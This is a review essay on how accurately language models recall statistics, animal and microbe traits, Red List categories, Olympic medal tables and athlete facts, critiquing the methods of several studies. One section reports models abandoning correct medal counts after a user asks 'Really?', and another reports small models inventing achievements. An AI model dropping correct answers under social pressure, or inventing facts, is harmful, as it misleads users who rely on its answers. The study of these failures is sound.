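The model's unemployment and inflation figures were close to the true values, and those for the years since 1990 were nearly indistinguishable from them on a graph. Its GDP growth figures had a correlation of about 0.79 with the published ones. They followed recessions and recoveries but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings. Its industrial production figures missed almost all of these short swings.

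Some of the errors were systematic. Estimates of inflation were too high by about 1 point on average in the 1970s and 0.6 points in the 1980s, and estimates of GDP growth were 0.2 to 0.4 points too high in every decade from the 1980s on. Estimates of industrial production growth were 2 to 4 points too low in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, but slightly too high after 2000.

Errors were much larger for the distant past. This may be because there is less text about it, but Crane and colleagues warn that the economy was also more volatile then. If a model's answer is close to an average of several neighbouring quarters, its error will be larger when those quarters differ more. Unemployment in the 2010s was easy to estimate, for example, because the rate fell slowly and steadily.

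Errors also rose toward the cutoff, roughly doubling over the last year for most of the four statistics, although this estimate comes from only a few quarters. Press releases and news articles report a figure immediately, but books and academic papers that discuss it take months or years to appear.

When the researchers asked about quarters up to 2027, the model kept giving numbers, which followed a smooth trend from the cutoff onwards. In its written reasoning, the model treated these numbers as forecasts, but a user who asked only for the number would not have seen this.

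### Mixing first-published and revised figures

News reports mostly cover the first estimate of GDP growth, while later revisions mainly interest specialists. Crane and colleagues therefore also asked the model for the first-published figures. For the 2010s, its error on these was 0.55 points, about half its error on the revised figures. But for the 1980s and 1990s, it did slightly worse on the first-published figures.

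To find out whether the model mixed the two vintages, the researchers used regression, which finds how much weight to give each of several series to predict another. They first tried to predict the model's answers about revised growth from 1980 to 2019 using only the published revised figures, which explained about 71% of the variation in the answers.

They then added the first-published figures. The share of variation explained rose to 74%, and both the first-published and revised figures had statistically significant weights. If the model had known revised growth and made only random mistakes, adding the first-published figures would not have helped.

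When the two weights had to add up to one, the best mixture was 59% revised figure and 41% first-published figure. For questions that asked for the first-published figure, the best mixture was 34% revised and 66% first-published.

If an agency first reported growth of 2% and later revised it to 4%, then with these weights the model would answer about 3.2% when asked for the revised figure and 2.7% when asked for the first. The wording of the question moves the answer in the right direction but not far enough, and neither answer matches either published figure.

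Both vintages are imperfect measurements of the same growth, so a rough estimate of how the economy was doing would resemble both. The weights therefore do not prove that the model stores both figures and averages them.

### Leakage from later quarters

An answer about one quarter may also contain information from the quarters after it. To test for this, Crane and colleagues asked for first-published GDP growth and told the model not to use data for any later quarter. For each quarter, they calculated two numbers:

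error = published growth − model's answer

surprise = published growth in the next quarter − economists' forecast of it

The forecasts come from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks economists for their predictions every quarter. The surprise is the part of the next quarter's growth that they did not expect. If the model follows the instruction, its error should be unrelated to the surprise. If later growth influences its answer, an unexpectedly strong next quarter will raise the answer and so lower the error as defined here.

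A direct comparison of errors and surprises found no relationship. The researchers then adjusted for the economists' forecast and for published growth in the quarter itself and the two before it. After this, each percentage point of surprise went with an answer 0.27 points higher for 1960 to 1989 and 0.16 points higher for 1990 to 2024, excluding 2020. The whole period still showed no significant relationship when it included 2020, the year the pandemic caused extreme swings.

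Crane and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. A model that mainly averaged neighbouring quarters should have shown the relationship in the direct comparison as well. The test also assumes that the economists' forecasts used all the relevant information available at the time.

The same regressions measure how much the model flattened GDP growth over time, giving figures that were too low for the strongest quarters and too high for the weakest. With the neighbouring quarters and the forecast held constant, an extra percentage point of published growth raised the model's answer by only about 0.23 points before 1990 and 0.49 points afterwards.

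The model's answers about when figures had come out were also only roughly accurate. For 13 monthly statistics, the researchers asked it which month's figure was the latest available on each day of a 60-week period starting in January 2014. On 20% of days, most answers for at least one statistic named a month whose figure had not yet come out. The opposite mistake, naming an older month when a newer figure was already out, was even more common.

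### Nearly exact recall up to the cutoff

*The Memorization Problem*, by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), reports much more precise recall. The paper warns economists who test models' forecasting ability on past data that a model can appear to predict an outcome it has memorized. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose knowledge cutoff is October 2023, for US statistics from January 1990 to February 2025.

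The table gives the mean absolute error (the average size of the gap between answer and truth) in percentage points. The last column gives the error from always answering with the average for the whole period.

| Statistic | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Always answering the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 | 1.34 |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 | 1.13 |
| Interest rate on 10-year government bonds | 0.06 | 0.48 | 1.62 |
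| GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.93 |

The errors after the cutoff are measured over only 17 months, or six quarters for GDP, and are still fairly small. Unemployment changes slowly, so a model can come close by giving a value from shortly before its cutoff. For euro-area unemployment, GPT-4o's error was lower after the cutoff (0.11 points) than before it (0.24).

The loss of recall is clearer for numbers that change quickly. The model's answers for the daily level of the S&P 500 share index were off by an average of 0.6% before the cutoff and 17% after it. For the monthly change in the number of US jobs, the error was 0.00% over the nine years before the cutoff and 97% after it. The error for the whole period from 1990 to the cutoff was 66%, so this model, too, was less accurate about the more distant past.

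GPT-4o's recall was less exact for some other large economies. Its mean error on inflation figures from before the cutoff was 0.06 points for the euro area, 0.24 for Japan, 0.36 for the United Kingdom and 0.58 for China. Lopez-Lira and colleagues did not test small or poor countries, so these results do not conflict with the large errors in WorldBench.

Telling GPT-4o to ignore later information did not work reliably. When only the general instructions set a 2010 cutoff, the model still gave GDP growth after 2010 with a mean error of 0.05 points. When the question repeated the restriction, the model declined to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and had a mean error of 0.59 points for the other 13. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that the larger error doesn't show that the model had stopped using later information, because it may have been imitating a less informed forecaster.

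### Why the two studies' accuracy figures differ

The results for GDP growth are the hardest to reconcile. GPT-4o's error was 0.15 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was above 1 point in every decade.

Some of the difference comes from how the researchers measured errors and what they asked for. A root mean squared error is never smaller than the mean absolute error of the same answers, and it is much larger when a few answers are far off. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also asked only about years since 1990, and only for the first estimate of GDP growth, which gets the most news coverage. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors on first-published growth were still 1.36 points in the 1990s, 1.09 in the 2000s and 0.55 in the 2010s.

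Another difference is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Lopez-Lira and colleagues set it to zero, while Crane and colleagues mostly used the default of one. This probably mattered little, because the correlation with published GDP growth hardly changed when Crane and colleagues also tried zero (0.786 instead of 0.791).

That leaves the models and the prompts, and the choice of model can make a large difference. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave nearly the same prompts to Meta's Llama 3.1, its error on GDP growth for dates before its own cutoff was 0.48 points, about three times GPT-4o's.

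The prompts may also matter. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked directly for a number, whereas Crane and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning first, which may have led it to work out a plausible figure from its general knowledge of the period instead of reproducing a stored one. Neither study tested this by giving the same model both kinds of prompt.

### Newer models and web search

Web search can solve much of the problem with recent values. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models with web search, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimate 16 US statistics every hour before their official release. When the models continued for five days after the release, their answers moved to the published figure. But these statistics are among the most widely reported in the world, and less widely reported ones, such as Chad's latest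 unemployment rate, may be harder to find.

Without search, newer models still misstate details of events they otherwise recall. In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 1,300 yes-or-no questions settled in 2023 and 2024. One answer was right that the actress Anna Sawai won an Emmy but dated the ceremony a week too late.

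An answer scored 1 if the outcome and the supporting facts were right, 0.5 if the outcome was right but the facts contained clear errors, and 0 if the outcome was wrong. Average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.87, depending on the model and the subject. These scores are only a limited measure of how accurately models know statistics, because the marking instructions allowed numbers to be off by about 10%. For example, an unemployment rate of 4.1% would have passed when the true figure was 4.4%.

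## Animal facts checked against biological databases

The average weight of a species hardly changes from year to year, so questions about it avoid most of the trouble with dates. Biologists have also measured thousands of species and published the results in databases. Researchers could therefore test models on animal weights as WorldBench tested them on country statistics, but few seem to have done so. The largest recent test of what models know about species covers where they live, how biologists classify them and how close they are to extinction.

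### Body mass and size

*Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?* (Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) tested whether two early language models, BERT and ELMo, represent how heavy things are. These models turn text into lists of numbers but don't hold conversations. The researchers trained a simple linear model to predict a noun's mass from each model's representation of the noun. They divided the possible masses into 12 ranges on a logarithmic scale, so a correct prediction meant roughly the right order of magnitude.

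For animals, the predictions were right 43% of the time with ELMo and 41% with BERT. Always choosing the most common range was right 30% of the time. The correct values came from numbers that web pages give for each noun, so the study measured agreement with web text rather than with measured animal weights.

*What Transformers Might Know About the Physical World* (Shi, 2021) tested several sizes of the T5 language model on 15 animals, from the mosquito to the elephant. For each of the 105 pairs of animals, Shi checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to a true statement, such as "A cat is smaller than a bear", than to its reverse. The smallest version did no better than chance, while the largest, with 11 billion parameters, did far better. The results for weight were similar.

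Larger animals are usually heavier, so a model could pass both tests without distinguishing size from weight. Shi therefore also used 15 pairs of objects in which the larger one is lighter, such as a balloon and a brick. The largest version of T5 usually identified the heavier object correctly, but it tended to pick that object as the larger one too.

*Large language models possess some ecological knowledge, but how much?* (Dorm, Millard and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both from 2024, on five tasks, including estimating species' traits. According to the study's code, *eco-llm*, the reference values for traits came from AVONET for birds and COMBINE for mammals. The headline results cover the other tasks. The models predicted whether a species occurs in a place about 20 percentage points more accurately than a naive baseline. They were much weaker at drawing range maps,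 and they beat random guessing by only about 10 points when classifying threats.

There is therefore little evidence on how far models' figures for body mass or lifespan tend to be from the measured values, especially for current models. A good test would also be hard to design, because a database may have few measurements for each species. *AVONET*, by Tobias, Sheard and colleagues, gives measurements of 90,020 birds from 11,009 species. This is about eight birds per species, and the averages for rare species may rest on fewer.

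Body mass varies so much across animals that a model could achieve an excellent rank correlation using only the general type of each animal, such as shrew, without having learned the weight of any particular species. Comparing its answers with a baseline, the average mass of each animal's close relatives, would show whether it had learned anything more.

### The Red List study

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) publishes the Red List, which sorts species by their risk of extinction. The main categories run from Least Concern through Near Threatened, Vulnerable and Endangered to Critically Endangered. A separate category, Data Deficient, is for species about which too little is known. Assessors choose among the main categories using numerical thresholds, for example for how fast a population is declining or how small its range is.

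*Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (Uryu, 2025) tested five models in August 2025: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models answered from memory about 21,955 species that the IUCN had assessed in 2022 or 2023. About 48% of the species were vertebrates, 45% plants, 6% invertebrates and 1% fungi.

| Task | What the model had to give | Mean score | Fully correct answers |
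|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy, from kingdom to family | One of several lettered options | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Threats | All that apply, from 12 categories | 46.4% | 0.2% |
| Countries where the species lives | All that apply, from a list of 195 | 45.6% | 20.4% |
| Red List category | One of nine codes | 27.2% | 27.2% |

The mean scores give partial credit for partly correct answers, except for the Red List category, where an answer is either right or wrong.

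The models' average accuracy on Red List categories was 27.2%, lower than the 32.2% they would have scored by always answering with the most common category. Uryu nevertheless lists this baseline among those the models beat. The only score given separately is that of the best model, GPT-4.1, which beat the baseline with 42.8%. Accuracy was highest for Data Deficient species (49.1%) and lowest for Near Threatened ones (9%).

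About 80,000 of the 109,755 answers were wrong. Uryu describes most of these errors as confusion between neighbouring categories. The most common was calling an Endangered species Vulnerable, which happened 2,862 times. Even if every other confusion between neighbours had been as common, all of them together would account for well under half of the errors.

Some of the remaining errors may be "null" answers, which the prompt told models to give if they could not determine a species' status. Exact matching would mark these as wrong, and the paper does not report how many there were. If there were many, the low score would partly reflect models following the instructions, which is a much smaller problem than confidently giving the wrong category.

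### Did the models list too many countries and threats?

Uryu reports that 77% of the countries the models named were wrong and calls this over-prediction. The figure comes from precision, the share of the listed countries that are correct, which averaged 23.4%. Recall, the share of the correct countries that a model listed, averaged 20.5%. If the models had only listed too many countries, their recall would have been high. Because both measures were low, the models seem to have left out correct countries at least as often as they added wrong ones.

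The 77% is also probably too high. Suppose a frog lives in Colombia and Ecuador, and a model lists Colombia, Ecuador and Peru. Precision and Jaccard similarity (the number of countries on both lists divided by the number on at least one) are both 2/3. The answer is not an exact match, but it adds to the average similarity. If any answers are partly correct, the average similarity must be higher than the share of exact matches.

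In Uryu's results, both are 20.4%. This would mean that no list was partly correct, which is hard to believe for nearly 22,000 species and conflicts with the mean score of 45.6%. The scoring program may have given partly correct lists a precision of zero.

The figures for threats have a similar problem. Uryu found that the models added an average of 1.7 false threats per species, and that 90.3% of answers included at least one correct threat. The reported recall is 2.9%. But there are only 12 threat categories, so an answer that names one correct threat has a recall of at least 1/12, or 8.3%, even for a species that faces all of them. If 90.3% of answers reach that minimum, the average recall must be at least 7.5%.

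The models may well have listed generic threats, such as agriculture, for species that do not face them. But the study cannot show whether the lists were too long overall, because it has no reliable count of the threats the models missed.

### Which species the models knew best

On taxonomy, the models scored 95.6% for vertebrates, 95.1% for plants, 89.1% for invertebrates and 87.5% for fungi. The gaps were much wider on other tasks. Accuracy on Red List categories was 35% for vertebrates and 19.3% for plants, and accuracy on countries was 53.5% for vertebrates and 16.7% for fungi.

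The ranking of vertebrate groups depended on the task. Taxonomy scores were 97.1% for amphibians, 96.3% for reptiles, 95.4% for mammals, 94.9% for fishes and 93.9% for birds. For Red List categories, mammals scored highest at 50.8%, followed by birds at 36.4%, fishes at 34.4% and amphibians at 33.5%.

Uryu argues that models do better on charismatic vertebrates, which get more attention from researchers and the public. The results for Red List categories fit this, since mammals scored highest, although only 193 of the species were mammals. The taxonomy results do not, since birds scored lowest despite being among the best-studied animals. Models were also better at naming the countries where amphibians live than those where mammals live, by 59.2% to 51%. Uryu attributes this to the small, well-defined ranges of many amphibians. For a frog that lives in only one country, a model has to give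 only one name.

### Architecture or missing knowledge?

The models did better on taxonomy than on Red List categories, and Uryu concludes from this that they are limited by their architecture and not only by a lack of data. In Uryu's view, models retrieve facts well but are poor at the kind of reasoning that assessors do, such as applying the threshold between Vulnerable and Endangered.

The study does not really test whether the models can apply the category thresholds, because each prompt named a species and explained the categories but gave no population counts or range sizes. The models had to remember the published category or guess it. An expert assessor who saw only the Latin name of an unfamiliar beetle would fail too. A test of reasoning would give the models the evidence from an assessment and ask which category it supports.

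The tasks also differed in how much a model had to know. For taxonomy, the correct answer was among the options. Accuracy was 98% when Uryu chose the wrong options at random and 91.8% when they were closely related to the right answer. For countries, the model had to compile a complete list from 195 names.

Latin names make taxonomy even easier. The first word is the genus, a group of closely related species that all belong to the same family. A model that has learned a genus's family can classify every species in it, including those it has never read about. Red List categories and countries often differ between species of the same genus, so the model has to learn them one species at a time. This difference alone could produce a large gap in accuracy between the tasks.

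Uryu also argues that architecture is the cause because all five models showed the same pattern. But the models all have broadly the same architecture and probably learned from similar text, so a shortage of text about obscure species would explain the pattern equally well. The differences within the study are also evidence against an architectural cause. GPT-4.1 scored 42.8% on Red List categories, compared with an average of 27.2%, and the same five models were right far more often about mammals than about plants. Some of that gap may come from how common each category is in the two groups.

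The study focused on general knowledge, so Uryu left out reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which work through a question step by step before answering. These models would have been especially useful for checking a claim about reasoning. Uryu also says training data limits the tested models and recommends making it more balanced instead of relying only on changes to the architecture.

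Some of the errors may also be outdated answers. If the IUCN moved a species from Vulnerable to Endangered in 2022, a model may still give the old category. Uryu did not compare the wrong answers with earlier assessments.

### A comparison with microbes

Microbes are a useful comparison because researchers have tested models on many of their traits in the same format. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) asked 31 models released between 2023 and 2025 about ten traits of 3,876 species, such as whether a species can move or causes disease in plants. The models had to choose from fixed answers and could not decline to answer.

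The researchers used balanced accuracy, which is calculated by measuring accuracy separately for each correct answer and averaging the results. If 90% of species can move, a model that always answers yes is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the average of 100% for species that can move and 0% for those that can't.

Mean balanced accuracy was 89.8% for whether a species forms spores but only 53%, barely better than guessing, for whether it forms biofilms (layers of cells that stick to surfaces). Neither question requires applying a complicated set of thresholds, so models can do very well on one kind of biological fact and very badly on another even when both require the same reasoning.

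Münch and colleagues also estimated how much has been written about each species by counting Google results for its name. *Escherichia coli* had 118 million and *Qipengyuania xiamenensis* had four. The researchers had models rate their own knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive and compared the ratings with the counts, but they did not compare the counts directly with accuracy. The rank correlation between ratings and counts was 0.70 for GPT-4 and 0.36 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini rated its knowledge as extensive for 1,391 species, compared with 111 for GPT-4.

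Balanced accuracy was 72.6% for species on which the models rated their knowledge as limited, 76.2% where they rated it as moderate and 79.7% where they rated it as extensive. Together with the Google counts, this suggests that models know widely discussed species somewhat better, though the evidence is indirect. Larger models were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.74 between accuracy and the logarithm of parameter count, but only 15 models had published sizes.

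Coverage did not explain the differences between the major groups of microbes, called phyla. Accuracy for each of the three largest phyla was within one point of the average, but it ranged from 72% to 92% across the smaller groups within them, called orders.

Species with fewer Google results also had more gaps in the reference data. The test cannot score a model on traits that nobody has recorded, so it leaves out many of the hardest questions about obscure species. Tests on animals probably have the same problem, since biologists are least likely to have measured the species that people write least about.

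### Estimating a species from its relatives

A model trained on little text about a species can still use what it learned about related ones. People may do something similar. Shi describes an earlier study in which people blind from birth ranked animals by size in almost the same order as sighted people. One explanation is that they had learned what kind of animal each one is and inferred its appearance from that. In a related approach, *LD-SDM* (2023) uses a language model's representation of a species to predict where it lives, even if the prediction system has had no data on that species.

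The model could estimate a species' body mass by recognising the genus from the name and giving a value near the average for the genus's better-known members. This would work well for most shrews, because they usually weigh about as much as their close relatives, but badly for a species whose weight differs a lot from the rest of its genus.

The snow leopard is a good illustration, although it is famous enough that a model would hardly need to guess its weight. Its Latin name is *Panthera uncia*, and the other members of its genus are the lion, tiger, jaguar and leopard. In round figures, lions and tigers weigh 160 kg, jaguars 80 kg and leopards 50 kg. Because weights vary by ratios, it makes sense to average their logarithms, which gives:

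(160 × 160 × 80 × 50)^(1/4) ≈ 100 kg

The Mongolian snow leopards described earlier averaged about 40 kg across the two sexes. An estimate of 100 kg is 2.5 times that weight. Its absolute relative error is 0.60, which is the 60 kg gap divided by the larger number, 100 kg. Its signed log error is +0.92.

If the model estimated a lion's weight from the other four species in the same way, it would answer about 71 kg instead of 160 kg, a signed log error of −0.81. This is shrinkage within a genus, and the two errors would nearly cancel in an average for big cats.

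Münch and colleagues think Claude 3.5 Sonnet overestimated the danger of one bacterium because its relatives are dangerous. They asked about biosafety levels, which set how carefully a laboratory must contain a microbe. The model correctly put all eight species that need level 3 in that category, but it also put *Brucella cytisi* there, which needs only level 1. Other species of *Brucella* cause serious disease, but biologists had only recently moved *B. cytisi* into that genus from *Ochrobactrum*.

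The researchers saw signs of the same problem with the shapes of cells. They used models to fill gaps in the reference data, then checked a sample of the new entries against published research. Among the sampled entries where a model had rated its knowledge as extensive, 26 had a clear result, and 21 of those were correct. The mistakes were mostly about features such as cell shape, where a model may have generalized from the rest of the genus to the species.

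## Athletes and sports results checked against the record books

Sports results are exact and public, so they should be useful for testing a model's memory. But published tests cover teams and events much better than individual athletes, and few seem to include questions about athletes' heights, weights or career totals. Many tests about sport don't measure memory for figures. The hardest questions in SportQA, some of which *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reuses, are about rules and tactics, and *CricBench* (2025) tests whether models can write queries for a database of cricket statistics.

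### Olympic medal counts

The most detailed test of memory is *Medal Matters* (Choi, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used the medal tables for the Summer and Winter Olympics from 1964 to 2022 to ask 596 questions about how many gold, silver and bronze medals a team had won at a given Games. Another 304 questions asked which country had finished in a given position, from first to tenth. The 12 models answered from memory, and only exact answers counted. In each prompt, the researchers included two worked examples from 1960 and asked for a very short answer.

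| Model | Gold medals | All medals | Country at a given rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.3% | 86.7% | 33.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 85.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 88.9% | 80.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.9% | 84.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 88.6% | 79.7% | 38.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.1% | 64.8% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.8% | 52.2% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 36.1% | 15.1% |
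| GPT-4o mini | 41.1% | 26.9% | 23.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.1% | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.1% | 20.3% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 14.9% | 4.7% | 13.5% |

These models are all from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the best ones gave the exact number of gold medals about nine times in ten. Medal tables are probably easier to learn than unemployment rates because they hardly change after the Games and many websites copy them. Some of the wrong answers may match a table from before officials reallocated medals. The study doesn't report how far off the wrong answers were.

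### Why the models did badly on ranks

Choi and colleagues find the low rank scores striking because a person who knew every country's medal count could work out the ranking. They conclude that models do not link related facts as people do, which they attribute to training models to predict the next word, but there are simpler explanations.

A medal question names a country and asks for a number, while a rank question gives a number and asks for the country. A model may recall a fact in one direction but not the other, so Calderon and colleagues test direct and reversed questions separately.

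The models also had to answer without writing out any working, because the prompt asked for only the country's name. To derive third place, a model needs the gold counts of all the leading teams and has to sort them, using silvers to break ties. Even with unlimited working, mistakes in the counts would add up. A model that got each gold count right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all ten leading teams right only 35% of the time (0.9^10), though many of the mistakes would not change the order.

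Choi and colleagues acknowledge that step-by-step reasoning might have helped, and that their results do not show that models cannot rank countries when given the counts. A useful test would be to have a model write out the medal table before naming the country.

The question is also ambiguous. The International Olympic Committee publishes no official ranking, and people in many countries rank by total medals, according to *The Olympic Medals Ranks, lexicographic ordering and numerical infinities* (2015). Choi and colleagues used the order on the Olympic website, which puts golds first. In the 2026 Winter medal table printed in *The Best Metal-Grabbing Games Ever* (2026), Italy is third by total medals and the Netherlands third by golds. Only three of the top ten places go to the same country under both orders, so a model that recalled this table perfectly but ranked by total would score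 30%. One of the worked examples implied the intended order by putting Italy third in 1960, when Germany won more medals overall, but a model could easily have missed that.

Next-word prediction also can't explain why GPT-4o scored 39.8% on ranks and Gemini 1.5 Pro 15.8%, since both models learned that way and were equally good at gold medal counts. Choi and colleagues may still be partly right, because Lehmann and colleagues found that models sometimes don't use values they have stored, even when comparing just two entities. But the rank scores are weak evidence for a basic difference between models and people.

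### Changing a correct answer after "Really?"

After each answer, Choi and colleagues replied "Really?" and told the model to start its next reply with yes or no, and to correct its answer if it said no. They offered no evidence that anything was wrong, but accuracy on gold medals fell in all 12 models, by 1 to 7 percentage points.

Accuracy fell more on the total number of medals. GPT-4 Turbo dropped from 86.7% to 67.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 84.2% to 63.9%, while the August version of GPT-4o dropped by less than 2 percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo lost only 3.5 points on golds but 17.5 on bronzes, so it apparently often kept the right number of golds and changed the other counts. On the rank questions, nine models did worse after being asked "Really?" and three did slightly better.

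The published figures on gold medals imply that Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed 20 correct answers to wrong ones and 8 wrong answers to correct ones, while 54 answers stayed wrong. So a user who saw this model change its answer would have had little reason to trust the second answer more than the first.

The worked examples may have made the models more likely to change their answers when questioned. In one of the two, the model gives a wrong medal count for Sweden and corrects it after "Really?". The researchers say the examples affected only the format of the answers, but the examples also showed that a first answer could well be wrong.

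Newer models differ widely in how often they abandon correct answers when challenged. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 maths and reasoning questions. Asking "Are you sure?" turned 72 of GPT-5.2's 133 correct answers into wrong ones, but only 2 of Gemini 3 Pro's 169. The wording also mattered, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 9 of its 131 correct answers after "Are you sure?" but 93 after "You are wrong!".

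The subject may also matter. When *Who Flips?* (2026) presented models with arguments for wrong answers, they gave up correct ones more readily on moral disputes, security studies and law than on mathematics. Neither of these newer studies used sports figures, so it's unclear how current models would respond if a user asked "Really?" after a medal count.

### Men's results by default

A question about an Olympic event can have two correct answers, because most sports hold separate events for men and women. Biester (2025), in *Sports and Women's Sports*, asked six models which countries won the medals in 338 team events between 1988 and 2021, half men's and half women's. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and Mistral's Nemo and Large.

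Biester scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when an answer omits a correct country or includes a wrong one. When the question specified the men's or women's event, average scores ranged from 0.58 for the smaller Llama to 0.97 for Mistral Large. No model's scores differed by a statistically significant amount between men's and women's events.

Biester then asked the questions without specifying the gender. If an answer named medal winners without saying whether they won the men's or women's event, Biester compared it with both results. In the 2012 rowing eights, for example, Germany, Canada and Britain won the men's medals, and the United States, Canada and the Netherlands won the women's. An answer of Germany, Canada and Serbia has an F1 of 2/3 against the men's result and 1/3 against the women's, a difference of 0.33 in favour of men.

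The average difference was between 0.27 and 0.29 for GPT-4o, Mistral Large and the larger Llama, but only 0.03 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini may still have favored one event, because a model that gives few correct results will match neither event well and can show a small difference despite a preference.

Answers that did state the gender gave only the men's results more often than only the women's, although the difference was not statistically significant for the Llama models. Artistic gymnastics was the clear exception, with an average score over both kinds of answer of −0.32, favouring women, compared with +0.36 for swimming and +0.43 for fencing. Biester notes that women have historically had a large share of American television coverage of gymnastics.

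With numerical facts, the same tendency would cause systematic errors. Someone who asks for the 100 metres world record, meaning the women's record, may get the men's time, which is too fast. Specifying the women's event should mostly solve this, because the models were about as accurate on women's results as on men's.

Outside sport, the gender gap may extend beyond ambiguous questions. In *Evaluating LLMs for Gender Disparities in Notable Persons*, Rhue, Goethals and Sundararajan (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to name Nobel laureates, Oscar winners and company founders. GPT-3.5's answers showed gender disparities. The disparities were smaller in GPT-4 but still present, especially in how often it declined to answer.

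### Individual athletes

In the largest test on individual athletes, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023, *Attention Satisfies*) asked three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 for the birth years of 13,631 basketball players. The model with 7 billion parameters gave the exact year for 18% of them, the 13-billion model for 22%, and the 70-billion model for 66%. All three did better on more popular players, and the larger models did better than the smaller ones on less popular players. An answer one year off counted as wrong, so the scores do not show how large the errors were.

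Small models make many mistakes even about famous athletes. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models to identify each of 42 well-known Polish athletes in one sentence. Each model answered five times per athlete, and an athlete counted as right only if all five answers were correct. The models with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters got 0, 2, 10 and 19 athletes right, respectively. More lenient marking, which did not penalize answers for being cut off, raised the counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33.

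The models typically identified the athlete correctly but added an invented achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered none of 26 questions about champions in baseball, American football and tennis. Six of the questions were about events after its knowledge cutoff, but ten were about well-known earlier events.

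Current commercial models are far more accurate about famous people. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna in October 2026 on 995 people whose biographies are among the most viewed on English Wikipedia, 229 of them from sport. The models chose the correct age bracket out of five for 97.1%, 99.2% and 98.1% of the people they recognised, though they could do this without knowing the exact age. Claude recognised 92.7% of the people, so it gave the right bracket for about 90% of the whole group.

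Famous people are easier for models because so many texts mention their ages or birth dates. Even the least-viewed third of this group were celebrities, and the models recognised between 89% and 99% of them. But a reserve goalkeeper in a second division may be mentioned in only a few lines of text. In *ADAM* (2025), a test of biographical knowledge, GPT-4 correctly answered about 65% of questions about little-known people and over 90% of those about very famous ones. The figures for Qwen2.5 7B were just over 20% and between 50% and 60%.

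An athlete's age also depends on the current date, and Wang and Song's prompt gave the year. Without it, a model may give the athlete's age when an old article was written. Asking for a date of birth avoids this problem.

### Season and match statistics

A basketball star's date of birth may appear in thousands of texts, but the number of points the player scored in a particular game may appear in only a few. An NBA team plays 82 games in a regular season, so training text can contain dozens of scores for one player from a single year, each beside teammates' scores from the same game. To recall the right score, a model has to link a name, a date and a number that all closely resemble others in the text.

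The numbers are also hard to infer. A guess based on a player's average might often be close but would rarely be exact, and it would miss the unusually good and bad games that people are most likely to ask about. In Corvi's *Measuring LLM Hallucinations in Stats-Rich Domains (Cricket T20)* (2025), a small test on a company blog, GPT-5 without search correctly answered 27 of 100 questions about individual cricket matches, declined 65 and got 8 wrong.

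Career totals appear in more texts than match scores do, but an active athlete's total can go out of date after every match. Since totals almost never fall, an outdated answer is nearly always too low, whereas an outdated unemployment rate can be too high or too low. A model that repeats old totals would understate active athletes' records compared with those of retired athletes, but no published test seems to have measured this.

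## Does coverage in training text predict accuracy?

Language models give the birth years of famous basketball players more accurately than those of obscure ones. The usual explanation is coverage, meaning that a model has more chances to learn a fact that appears more often in its training text. Most of the evidence is correlational and comes from studies that count documents or use popularity as a proxy for coverage. Only the few experiments that controlled the training text can show that greater coverage causes greater accuracy.

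### Counting documents and page views

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the documents in models' training text that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about where Dante was born, these were documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

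These counts were rough. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question. But questions about rare facts do not seem to have been inherently harder. On a second set of questions, people who were given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

Counting documents requires access to the training text. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views instead. They tested ten models on about 14,000 questions they wrote from Wikidata entries. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer ranged from about 0.1 for a small model to about 0.4 for the best version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

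Larger models did better mainly on popular entities. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, and the far larger GPT-3 got only 19%.

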